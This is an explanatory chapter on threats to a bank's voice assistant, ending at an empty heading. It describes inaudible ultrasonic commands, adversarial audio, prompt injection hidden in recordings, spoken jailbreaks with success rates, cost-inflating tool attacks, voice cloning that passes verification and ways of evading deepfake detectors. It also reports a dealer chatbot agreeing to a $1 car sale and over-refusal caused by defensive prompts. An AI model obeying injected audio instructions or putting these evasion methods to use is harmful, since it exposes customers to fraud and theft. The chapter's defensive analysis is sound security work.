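A language model produces likely text, which can be false. It may also give an answer that accurately reflects an outdated document. Either error becomes harmful when a person or a program acts on it.

Suppose a customer asks whether she can send £300 to her sister and still pay the rent tomorrow. The assistant overlooks a pending card payment and tells her that she can. She approves the transfer and the transfer tool works correctly, but the rent payment fails and the bank charges her a fee.

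Software can act on an error even faster. Invicti describes a developer's assistant that reports a nonexistent security flaw as critical, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it. At the bank, a model that misclassifies a refund as fraud could request a card block while the customer is waiting to pay for petrol.

A reply can itself be a harmful action. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for $1 and called this a "legally binding offer". A customer had told the chatbot to agree with everything. The bank's assistant could also promise a refund because of an honest misunderstanding.

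False answers do more damage when people stop checking them, a problem often called over-reliance. If one call summary in 200 contains a serious mistake and the bank handles 10,000 calls a day, it stores 50 bad summaries daily. A clerk who reads 20 summaries a day will see a bad one about every ten days, and she may not recognise it. Because she so rarely finds a mistake, checking the summaries seems to her a waste of time.

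Security checklists differ on whether they include false answers that no attacker caused. Moia and colleagues classify threats by what an adversary aims to do. Their list includes an attacker who makes a model give useless answers, but not a model that gives a false answer without an attacker. OWASP's list includes misinformation.

A company has a reasonable case for leaving false answers out of its threat model. An attacker looks for the weakest point and changes tactics when a defence works, but nobody does this when a model simply makes a mistake. Attacks and mistakes need different tests, and the company may have a separate team that checks the quality of answers. Security staff may then spend little time on false answers, even if those answers do a lot of harm.

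The bank should still include wrong answers in its list of threats, because the customer with the unpaid rent has lost money whatever the cause. It can leave out errors that nobody would act on, such as the wrong founding year for a branch, to keep the list manageable. For each remaining answer, the team asks who or what will act on it and how they would notice an error.

### One cheap request, many expensive calls

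A correct answer can also cause harm if it costs too much to produce. Suppliers usually charge for each token a model reads or writes. An attack that runs up this bill is called denial of wallet, but an ordinary caller can run it up too.

Suppose a customer asks, "How much have I spent at each shop over the last three years?" The balance tool returns one month of payments at a time, so the model needs 36 calls to request the data and a 37th to answer. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program resends the whole context window each time, including every month of payments fetched so far.

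Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input. If N is the number of model calls, P the size of the starting window and T the size of each tool result, the total is N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T. With an invented 3,000 tokens for the starting window and 2,000 for each month of payments, the customer's question requires:

37 × 3,000 + (37 × 36 / 2) × 2,000 = 1,443,000 tokens

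A simple question about last month's payments needs two model calls and one tool result, or 2 × 3,000 + 2,000 = 8,000 tokens. At an invented price of £2 per million tokens, the simple question costs 1.6p and the three-year question £2.89, about 180 times as much. If 100 of the bank's 10,000 daily callers asked the three-year question and everyone else asked the simple one, those 100 calls would cost more than the other 9,900 combined.

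The cost also rises faster than the amount of data. A question about six years would cost nearly four times as much as one about three, because the program resends each result with every later call. These figures exclude the model's output and any discount for text that the supplier has recently processed.

The number of steps can grow for other reasons too. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", and that an agent may repeat a failed step many times. Even a single model call can be expensive when it involves hidden reasoning. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes an earlier attack, OverThink, that plants difficult decoy problems in documents the model retrieves, so the model uses computation on them before it answers.

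Zhang and colleagues studied attackers who control a tool that the victim's agent already uses. The tool returns plausible but unnecessarily long results, which the agent's software keeps and resends. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 for a normal session. This threat doesn't currently apply to the bank, because the bank runs all three of its tools itself, but it would apply if the bank bought a tool from another company.

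*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a malicious tool server that raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times while still letting the agent complete its task. A user who checks only the agent's answer may therefore notice nothing until the bill arrives.

Deleting old tool results can make tasks fail, because the model may still need them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that needed earlier results completed only 2 of 12 tasks when the software deleted them. A spending limit can also cut off a customer partway through a legitimate request, and if all callers share one limit, an attacker who uses it up can block everyone else.

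For each kind of request, the team should ask how many model and tool calls it can start, whose budget covers them, and whether they stop when the user hangs up.

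## Attacks that reach a voice assistant as sound

Most of the threats so far would also work against a text-based assistant. The bank's assistant takes in sound, so a television, an echo or a bad line can change what reaches the model. The team can find these threats by tracing the sound from its source to the model.

| Stage | Threat | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker or broadcast | A television, advert or song contains words that the software treats as a request | The television says "yes" while the assistant is waiting for the caller to confirm |
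| Air or a solid surface | Sound that nobody notices carries a command, or noise covers the caller's words | A device near the caller plays sound too high for people to hear |
| Microphone | The electronics turn inaudible sound into ordinary speech | This happens in the caller's phone, which the bank doesn't control |
| Telephone line | Compression and lost data damage or remove words | "Don't send it" arrives as "send it" |
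| Wake-word detector | The detector activates by mistake or fails to activate | Does not apply, because the call starts the session |
| Transcription | The software writes the wrong words, or words that nobody said | A request for £1,000 becomes a request for £100 |
| Model | Tone, background speech or a hidden signal changes the reply | Applies in full only if the bank adopts an audio-language model |

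Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* that picking up an instruction does not establish who gave it, whether they were addressing the assistant, or whether they had the authority to give it. Suppose the customer's husband is on his own phone in the same room and says, "Just pay the whole bill." The software may transcribe him correctly, but he isn't the customer, he wasn't talking to the assistant, and he has no right to use her account. A wake word helps a smart speaker tell whether someone is addressing it. The bank's line has no equivalent, so the assistant may treat anything it picks up during the call as meant for it.

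### Commands that people cannot hear

Researchers have been sending inaudible commands to voice assistants since at least 2017, when a team published DolphinAttack. The method exploits an imperfection in microphones. For ordinary speech, a microphone's output is roughly proportional to the sound that reaches it. At very high frequencies, other terms start to matter:

output = k₁s + k₂s² + k₃s³ + …

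Here s is the incoming sound, and the k values describe the microphone. The squared term creates new frequencies, including the differences between the frequencies in s. An attacker can shape a sound too high-pitched for people to hear so that these differences form a spoken command in the recording.

*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of older attacks. DolphinAttack and SurfingAttack needed special ultrasonic equipment, and SurfingAttack sent its signal through a tabletop to a phone lying on it. NUIT, a later attack, used ordinary loudspeakers. All three were sensitive to the device and the room, and distortion made them unreliable for anything much longer than a short command.

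*Sirens' Whisper* corrects for the distortion in advance, so an ordinary loudspeaker can deliver a whole spoken jailbreak. In tests of physical conditions, the language model Grok-4 received a transcript of the recorded sound. It failed to refuse 78% of the harmful requests when the loudspeaker was one metre from the microphone, and 76% at four metres. With background noise of 50 to 60 decibels, roughly the level of a conversation, the figure was 72% to 78%. Turning the loudspeaker side-on lowered it to 70%. Distance and room noise therefore protect people much less than the older attacks suggested, at least within one room.

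The researchers also asked 32 people to tell recordings with the hidden signal from recordings without it. The participants were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were all at least 21, though, and younger people can often hear higher pitches, so a teenager might notice the signal.

A telephone line can't carry sound this high, but the caller's microphone turns it into speech before it enters the line, so this limit doesn't protect the bank. Ling and colleagues varied the noise, distance, angle and recording device, but not the phone connection, so it is unclear how well the assistant would recognise the command over a call. The attacker would also need a loudspeaker near the right customer while she was talking to the bank, which is much harder to arrange than a one-penny payment with hostile text in its reference.

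If an attack worked, the bank might struggle to prove it, because two of the three recording devices that Ling and colleagues tested removed the high frequencies and kept only the speech those frequencies had produced.

### Commands that a device plays to itself

A smart speaker has a loudspeaker and a microphone in the same case. Esposito (2023) showed in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* that an attacker could use an Amazon Echo Dot's own loudspeaker to give it commands. The attacker gets the device to play audio that contains the wake word and a command, for example through a radio stream. The microphone picks up the command, and the device carries it out. The attacker therefore doesn't need any equipment in the victim's home.

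Esposito found three vulnerabilities, which Amazon acknowledged and partly fixed. The attack worked because smart speakers had little or no way to check who was speaking. A PIN only partly solves this, because the user has to say it aloud and anyone within earshot can learn it. Rejecting all artificial speech would stop these commands, but it would also shut out disabled people who use a synthetic voice. Esposito therefore proposed a detector that rejects commands spoken by the device itself and can still allow other synthetic speech.

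The bank's assistant could have a similar problem without an attacker. Suppose the caller is on speakerphone and the assistant says, "Say yes to send five hundred pounds." The caller's microphone may pick up some of that sound. If the phone doesn't cancel the echo and the software transcribes it as the caller's reply, the assistant will take its own "yes" as confirmation of the transfer.

### Small changes that alter a transcript

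Another older family of attacks starts with a harmless recording, such as a song, and changes it slightly. People still hear the song, but transcription software produces text that the attacker chose. The changed recording is called an adversarial example. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise L(M(x + δ, c), t), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

- x is the original recording, stored as a long list of numbers.
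- δ is the change, with one number to add to each number in x.
- M is the system under attack.
- c is everything else the system receives, such as the user's question. For plain transcription software, there may be nothing else.
- t is the text the attacker wants.
- L is the loss, a number that falls as the system's output gets closer to t.
- ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change. The letter p selects the way of measuring it, such as by its total energy or its largest single value.
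- ε is the largest change the attacker allows.

A larger ε makes the attack easier but also more audible. An attacker with a copy of the system can repeatedly calculate which small adjustments would lower L and make them. Without a copy, the attacker has to submit many versions and learn from the responses.

The altered sound must also still work after it is transmitted. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) made ten adversarial recordings with each of eight earlier attacks and sent them through the video-calling program Zoom. Six attacks failed every time, one worked once, and one worked all ten times, but only with more noise. Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to compression, noise suppression and filtering, and data lost or delayed on the network.

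The researchers then designed an attack around these obstacles, and all ten of its recordings worked over Zoom. The original sound was about 40 times as powerful as the added noise, compared with about nine times for the eighth attack. Call compression therefore defeats attackers who ignore it but may not stop those who prepare for it. Preparing took up to 1,500 queries to a public transcription service. The bank's attackers could practise in the same way if the bank used transcription software that anyone can query or download.

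These results come from internet calls, which usually carry a wider range of frequencies than an ordinary telephone line. The closest telephone result that Liu and colleagues cite is an earlier attack by Abdullah and colleagues, which worked over telephone networks. It made the transcript wrong while people heard the right words, but the attacker couldn't choose which words appeared in the transcript. At the bank, such an attack would be more useful for disrupting calls than for stealing money.

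An impostor who is already on the call has little need for adversarial audio, because he can say what he wants the transcript to contain. Such audio is more useful to an attacker who isn't on the call and doesn't want the customer to notice the attack.

### Mishearing, invented text and noise

Ordinary transcription errors probably affect far more of the bank's calls than adversarial audio does. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which presents a filter for malicious speech, gives a typical word error rate of 8% to 12% for noisy speech. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At a rate of 10%, and if errors were independent, a ten-word request would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of containing at least one error. Most of these errors are harmless, such as "a" in place of "the", but some are not, such as a missing zero in a transfer.

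A transcript that drops one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, systems judged whether short texts read aloud were positive or negative. Ultravox and its matching cascade sometimes made the same mistake, and 66% of those shared mistakes involved a faulty transcript. The paper notes that a single missing negation can cause such a mistake. If the caller says "No, don't send it" and the transcript reads "No, send it", the assistant might treat her refusal as a correction and make the transfer.

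Transcription software can also invent text. Models such as Whisper generate a transcript token by token, much as a language model generates a reply, and they can produce a fluent sentence from silence or background noise. Suppose the caller puts the phone down to look for her card, and the software transcribes the pause as "Yes, thank you." If the assistant had just asked her to confirm a transfer, it could not tell from the text that she hadn't answered. The bank could find the error later only if it had kept a recording of the call.

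Noise can also stop a device from recognising commands. Esposito describes attacks that do this, which are a form of denial of service. Some target the wake-word detector. *Adversarial Music* (2019), for example, used music to stop the detector from responding. At the bank, traffic noise is a more likely cause than an attack. A customer who has just lost her purse may be calling from a busy street, and if the assistant can't make out her request, it can't block her card.

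*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* also measured the effect of other people's voices in the background. When these were as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which takes in sound directly, lost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy on the positive-or-negative test, and the strongest cascade lost 2.6. These losses may understate the difficulty for a bank, because its assistant needs every digit of an account number, whereas the tone of a sentence is often clear from half its words.

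### When the model receives the sound itself

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that cascades like the bank's remain widely used because their parts are easy to combine with existing language models. Wang and colleagues distinguish audio-language models that turn sound into continuous numerical features from those that turn it into discrete units, which enter the model's sequence much like pieces of text. In both designs, the caller's tone, a barking dog and a conversation across the room can influence the reply.

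A filter that reads only a transcript misses much of the information in the audio. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* lists whispering, signs of stress and traces of synthetic speech among the information that transcription removes. According to the same paper, making and checking a transcript also adds 250 to 320 milliseconds.

A filter that checks a transcript of the audio can miss an attack even when the transcript is correct. An attacker can alter a recording to affect one particular audio-language model. Separate transcription software may be unaffected and write down the harmless words that a person would hear. The filter then approves the text, while the model responds to something in the audio that the text doesn't contain.

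An attacker who plants hidden behaviour in a voice assistant during training can use either a phrase or a way of speaking as the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* is about hidden behaviours that a particular speaker activates. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which accents and emotions worked as triggers, even with few poisoned examples. A customer could then activate the behaviour by accident, just by sounding upset.

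Ultravox and its matching cascade also make similar mistakes. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. But tone can still affect a model that makes poor use of it, so the bank could take on the extra exposure without gaining much.

### Hidden instructions in a recording

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker alters a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, and a user then gives it to an assistant and asks a question about it. The attacker has white-box access to the model but doesn't know what the user will ask.

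The formula above describes the basic attack, where t is a reply chosen by the attacker. Once the model starts producing that reply, it may act on it as if the user had made the request. Chen and colleagues extended the attack in two main ways. First, they prepared each recording against many different questions and increased the weight the model gave to the altered sound. Second, they shaped the changes to resemble the natural echo of a room, which is harder to notice than added hiss.

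The researchers tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Mini. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing a normal request to misusing a tool. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on questions they had not used to prepare the recordings. SpeechGPT was an exception, at 15% to 42%, perhaps because it has only 1,000 audio units for the attack to work with.

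In one test, the attack was meant to make the assistant read the user's calendar and email it to someone else. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox but 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often requested the user's confirmation before sending the email. A confirmation step can therefore interrupt the attack, but in this test it occurred only when the model generated a request. The bank would do better to have the program require confirmation.

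Attacks meant to misuse a tool also worked on commercial agents, succeeding 58% of the time against a Phi-4 agent from Microsoft Azure, and 65% and 41% of the time against two agents from Mistral AI. The researchers used recordings that had already worked on a model they ran themselves, so these rates are for attacks selected in advance. The 41% rate came from recordings made for a smaller model in the same family, so an attacker doesn't always need a copy of the exact target.

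All of these models received the audio digitally, the commercial agents through their programming interfaces. Nobody played it through a loudspeaker or sent it over a phone line, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether an attack would work from a radio playing near one of the bank's callers. They would be much more relevant if the bank let customers upload voice messages in its app and passed the files to an audio-language model, because an altered file would then arrive intact.

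The title's claim that the changes are imperceptible also needs some caution. Chen and colleagues measured audio quality with formulas and did not test human listeners. They compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had natural echo, so someone who knew the original might notice a difference.

Simple defences did little. Warning the model about injected instructions lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own reply caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. A detector that examined how the model distributed its attention between the recording and the question found 93% of attacks, but only 69% when the attacker adjusted the recording to evade it. The detector needs access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model may not have.

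### Spoken jailbreaks in ten open models

Jailbreak tests say little about fraudulent transfers, but they do show whether a model's safeguards still work when a request arrives as speech.

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed forbidden requests inside stories read by a synthetic voice. They report a success rate of 98.26% on models that included Gemini 2.0 Flash. This number is hard to compare with results from other papers, which use different models, requests and numbers of attempts.

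Feng and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 by testing several attacks under the same conditions on ten open models. They sort attacks into four layers:

- Semantic attacks change the words, for example by putting a harmful request in a story or among innocent questions.
- Acoustic attacks change the way of speaking, including the accent, emotion, age or language.
- Signal attacks change the recording, for example with noise, echo or a different speed.
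- Embedding attacks change the numerical representation inside the system. The researchers reviewed these but did not test them.

The researchers turned 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests into synthetic speech. For acoustic and signal attacks, they tried 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. They also tested two defences: a guard model called VoiceShield, which checks the audio first, and a system prompt that tells the model to be careful. The success rates and refusals are averages over the ten models. The times are for one request without a defence, including preparation.

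| Test | Layer | Time | No defence | Guard model | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, unaltered | None | 3.3 s | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak read aloud | Semantic | 10.7 s | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a story | Semantic | 11.9 s | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless material | Semantic | 11.2 s | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 ways of speaking | Acoustic | 74.8 s | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
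| 20 altered recordings | Signal | 58.5 s | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not an attack | Not applicable | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Changing the way of speaking had the highest success rate, but it had 20 attempts. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain this, because the altered recordings also had 20 attempts and half the success rate. The story had only one attempt and took about a sixth of the time, so it may be the more practical attack. The guard model blocked nearly all the jailbreaks read aloud but barely reduced the success rate of changing the way of speaking.

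The defensive prompt was more effective overall, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Those requests came from a jailbreak benchmark, so ordinary banking questions might be refused less often. Still, even a 5% rate of wrongful refusals would affect 500 callers a day at a bank that takes 10,000 calls, so the bank would need to measure the rate before adopting such a prompt.

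The guard added about 0.14 seconds to requests it let through. It saved time on those it blocked, because the model didn't have to answer. The defensive prompt also appeared to speed up answers, but that comparison is based on only two requests that all ten models answered.

Feng and colleagues used only synthetic speech and did not play it over the air. They also did not test commercial systems, whose additional safeguards may produce quite different results.

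### How the two designs compare

The table compares the bank's cascade with an audio-language model that has no separate transcript.

| Threat | Cascaded assistant | Audio-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inaudible command | Exposed, but the command appears in the transcript | Exposed, and no transcript shows the command |
| Small changes to a recording | Can produce a false transcript | Can change the reply or tool request directly |
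| Accent, emotion and tone | Mostly lost in transcription, though an accent can cause errors | Can affect what the model refuses |
| Speech by someone else | Can enter the transcript as the caller's words | Enters with the caller's speech, and the model may confuse the two |
| Mishearing | Affects every later stage, but staff can compare the transcript with the recording | Can affect the reply without leaving a written error to find |
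| Invented text | The transcript can contain words that nobody said | The model can respond to something that nobody said |
| Background voices | Lost less accuracy in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* | Lost more accuracy in the same tests |
| Filter that reads text | Can check every transcribed word, but not the sound | Cannot check the caller's input |

Cascades are vulnerable to some of these attacks too. *Sirens' Whisper* worked on both cascades and audio-language models. The share of requests not refused was 98% for GLM-4-Voice and 58% for Qwen-Omni, both audio-language models. For the bank, the main advantage of its cascade is that it creates a written record of the sound before the model receives it. With an audio-language model, the bank would need to keep the recording and transcribe it separately to have a comparable record.

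In both designs, the bank's program can still check the payee and amount before a transfer, whatever sound led to the request. But if a nearby device can also supply the customer's "yes", she needs another way to approve the transfer, such as a button in the bank's app.

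## Cloned voices, false identity and recorded speech

When a bank's voice assistant takes spoken requests, and the bank also uses the caller's voice to check who she is, an attacker who can copy a customer's voice can call, pass as her and ask for a transfer. He can do this without a hidden command or hostile text.

### How speaker verification works

Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe the stages that current systems share. At the bank, they would work like this:

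1. Enrolment: the customer provides samples of her speech. A neural network turns them into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that represents how she sounds, and the bank stores it as her voiceprint.
2. New sample: someone calls in her name, and the same network turns the caller's speech into a second embedding.
3. Similarity score: the software measures how close the two embeddings are.
4. Threshold: the software accepts the caller if the score is above a value that the bank has set.

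A common score is cosine similarity, which treats the embeddings as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a is the stored embedding, b is the new one, a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Two identical embeddings score 1.

The software can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance lets in an impostor, and a false rejection turns away the real customer. Suppose the bank tests the software on 1,000 customers and 1,000 impostors. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts 30 impostors and rejects 10 customers. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepts 10 impostors and rejects 30 customers. At some threshold in between, the two error rates are the same, at perhaps 2%. This is the equal error rate, which researchers use to compare systems by a single number.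 A bank would normally set a stricter threshold, because an impostor can empty an account, while a rejected customer can answer security questions.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set a very strict threshold for voice authentication, with a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, for impostors using their own voices. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The clones passed 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time, depending on the program.

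Their abstract says that the clones bypass commercial systems, but the experiment used a research verifier that they trained themselves. A bank's product might do better or worse. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would stop the average clone but also turn away many real customers. The clones' average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, and Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two genuine samples from one person.

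### Replay, cloning and attacks on the detector

A verifier measures how similar two voices are, so a good copy gets a good score. Banks can add spoofing detection, which looks for signs that the speech is a recording or came from a machine. It runs alongside the verifier on the same audio. In a strict system, the caller must also repeat a random phrase, and transcription software checks the words. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, write the condition for acceptance roughly like this:

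V(x, customer) and D(x) and T(x, phrase)

Here x is the caller's audio, V is the verifier, D is the spoofing detector and T is the check on the words. All three checks must accept the audio, but the attacks differ in which ones they have to overcome.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Plays a recording of the customer | The random phrase, which the recording is unlikely to contain |
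| Speech synthesis | Types words, and software speaks them in her voice | The spoofing detector |
| Voice conversion | Talks normally, and software changes his voice into hers | The spoofing detector |
| Attack on the detector | Alters cloned speech to remove the signs of a machine | Limits on time and on the number of attempts |

Replay is the oldest of these attacks, and Kamel and colleagues date the first documented case to the 1990s. Human impressionists are a smaller threat, since Kassis and Hengartner report that voice verification systems resist mimicry.

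They developed the attack on the detector themselves in 2023. They suspected that detectors rely on a few obvious differences between human and machine speech, so they used simple signal processing to remove those differences from cloned speech. They tested the result against 14 detectors, five verifiers and two commercial transcription services. In the best case for the attacker, the altered speech passed the whole system within six attempts 99% of the time. It took about four seconds to prepare and still worked over the telephone network.

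Speech generators and detectors have both changed since then, so the 99% figure is not an estimate for 2026. It still shows that limiting the number of attempts may help little. If the six attempts were independent, a 99% overall success rate would mean each had a 54% chance of success, and three attempts would still succeed about 90% of the time.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) gives an example of a shortcut that detectors learn. In two widely used collections of test recordings, the genuine clips had longer silences at the beginning and end than the fake ones, so a detector could score well by measuring silence while learning very little about voices. Some fakes also contained perfect digital silence, which never occurs in a real room. An attacker can evade a detector that relies on digital silence by filling the gaps with faint background sound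 from a real room.

### Unfamiliar generators and telephone lines

Hong and colleagues also tested a leading type of detector. When the fake speech came from the three programs used in training, its equal error rate was 0.83%, even though the speakers were new. When the speech came from eight other generators, the rate rose to 24.84%: the detector wrongly flagged about 39 of 157 genuine clips and missed about 42 of 169 fakes. The second figure is imprecise because the test had only 326 clips.

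King considers unfamiliar generators the hardest problem in the field, because a detector trained on known fakes learns the traces of the programs that made them. He also cites work in which some detectors failed after researchers changed a detail of a familiar generator, such as its training data or random seed. He thinks a typical computer science undergraduate could make such changes.

Many newer generators produce speech with a neural codec, a network that compresses speech into units and rebuilds it. Researchers often can't get enough speech from these generators, so they pass genuine recordings through a codec and train detectors on the result. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech* that detectors trained this way often do poorly on actual generated speech. They built a harder test with 40 generators that the detectors had not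 been trained on.

Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, reports a method that cuts the equal error rate on unfamiliar codecs by 60.9% compared with the best earlier system. This is a relative improvement, so an error rate of 10% would fall to 3.9%. But traces of a codec may become less useful as evidence of a fake, because King expects internet calling services to adopt neural codecs for ordinary speech, and genuine callers' voices would then carry similar traces. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds that detectors that reliably catch uncompressed fakes get worse once a neural codec has compressed the audio.

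Synthetic speech is harder to detect over a call, even without a new generator, because noise suppression and compression can erase the small flaws that a detector looks for. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat and five other internet services. Detectors trained on existing public collections had equal error rates of 34% to 50% on the combined test of original and transmitted speech, where 50% is no better than chance. A detector trained on the researchers' own clean recordings had an equal error rate of 5.42% before transmission and 13.79% after it. Training on matched pairs of clean and transmitted recordings reduced the rate after transmission to 6.77%.

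Those were internet calls, whereas Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) came much closer to the bank's situation in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*. They had 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent phone calls to a call centre, using speech generators of their own choice. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech. At that setting, the best overall detector caught 88.2% of clones fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

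Training data mattered more than size in this study. When both were trained on speech that had passed through a phone call, a model with 3.55 million parameters caught 89.4% of the directly fed clones, slightly more than a model almost 90 times as large. If the bank buys a detector, it should ask what kind of calls the supplier trained it on. The collection had only 1,120 fake segments, and its participants were acting. A professional fraudster might prepare more carefully or be less patient with the software.

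### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily calls use a cloned voice. The bank buys a detector that catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls.

- Clones caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Genuine calls flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8, or about 200
- Total alarms: about 209

Only 9 of the 209 alarms (about 4.3%) are real. The detector classifies most calls correctly, but genuine calls are so much more common than clones that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the clones. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of genuine calls while still catching 90% of clones.

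The published results lead to the same difficulty. The table applies them to the same 10,000 calls.

| Detector | Clones caught | Genuine calls flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 9.0 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Delgado and colleagues, clone fed into the phone | 8.8 | 100 | 8.1% |
| Delgado and colleagues, clone played through a loudspeaker | 7.6 | 100 | 7.1% |
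| Hong and colleagues, unfamiliar generators | 7.5 | 2,482 | 0.3% |

The last row uses the equal error rate. A bank would be stricter about flagging speech as cloned, to avoid thousands of false alarms a day, and would therefore catch fewer clones.

In the constructed example, a caller who triggers an alarm still has a 96% chance of being genuine. If the program responded to every alarm by hanging up or freezing the account, it would affect about 200 innocent customers a day. Investigating each alarm for five minutes would take staff more than 17 hours a day, and they might stop looking closely after twenty false alarms in a row. The alarm should instead trigger something that a real customer can complete quickly, such as a second identity check before a transfer. The bank also has to protect transfers when there is no alarm, because one cloned voice in ten doesn't trigger one.

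The bank could also act only on alarms from calls where money could be stolen. Suppose 1,000 of the calls involve a transfer, including all ten with cloned voices. The same detector would raise about 29 alarms on those calls, and 9 of them (31%) would be real.

Some callers may also be flagged far more often than the average. An average rate of 2% could mean 1% for nine-tenths of callers and 11% for the rest, perhaps because of an accent or a noisy line. Noise alone raised the equal error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, though training on noisy speech brought it down to 2.55%. Some genuine customers may also use synthetic speech, such as the people King mentions with motor neurone disease, who speak through a synthetic copy of their own voice. A perfect detector would flag them on every call, so the bank needs another way to identify them.

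### Voices that deceive people

An attacker can also skip the software and deceive a member of staff. In November 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people whom they accuse of stealing about $129 million this way. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* sets out the alleged method:

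1. An accounting employee receives a message through an electronic signature service, apparently from the chief executive. It describes a confidential deal and asks the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement.
2. The employee joins a phone or video call, where software imitates the chief executive's voice and sometimes his face.
3. The "chief executive" refers the employee to a lawyer at an international firm. Another member of the group plays the lawyer, usually under the name of a real one.
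4. The "lawyer" insists on secrecy and gives the account number for the transfer.

No court has yet tested these allegations, and the six successful thefts that prosecutors describe individually add up to about $32 million. The cloned voice is only one part of the deception. The non-disclosure agreement discourages the employee from asking a colleague, and the lawyer looks like independent confirmation even though the fraudsters supplied him.

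No speaker verification was involved, so a better verifier on the bank's customer line would not prevent a similar theft. In one alleged case, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it before the money left. The team should therefore add staff telephones to its drawing and ask who can move money when a familiar voice tells them to.

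Attackers can also target customers. Anyone can ring the bank, record its voice assistant, clone the voice and use it to call customers and say, "We have noticed a suspicious payment. Please read me the code we just sent you." The customer has no verification software and must judge the voice by ear. Samoa News' *AI is supercharging money scams* cites a study in which listeners identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. It also reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. Investment fraud made up $632 million of that, so the total is a poor measure of losses from cloned voices.

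The bank could add a watermark to everything its assistant says, an inaudible mark that identifies the speech as synthetic. This would help listeners identify recordings of the assistant, but a fraudster would not watermark his own fakes. Pal, Juvela and colleagues also warn in *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* that modern audio processing can remove watermarks. It can also remove the protective noise that people can add to recordings of themselves to make their voices harder to clone.

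An assistant might also imitate someone without any fraudster being involved. Some speech models generate audio by continuing the audio they receive. If the bank switched to such a model, the assistant could in principle carry on in the caller's voice and produce a "yes" that she never said, and anyone who later listened to the recording might take it for her consent. The bank's current speech synthesis avoids this problem by using a fixed voice, as long as the person who supplied the voice agreed to it. King notes that some privacy software disguises a speaker by substituting the voice of a real person from a database, which means it impersonates that person.

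### What recordings give away

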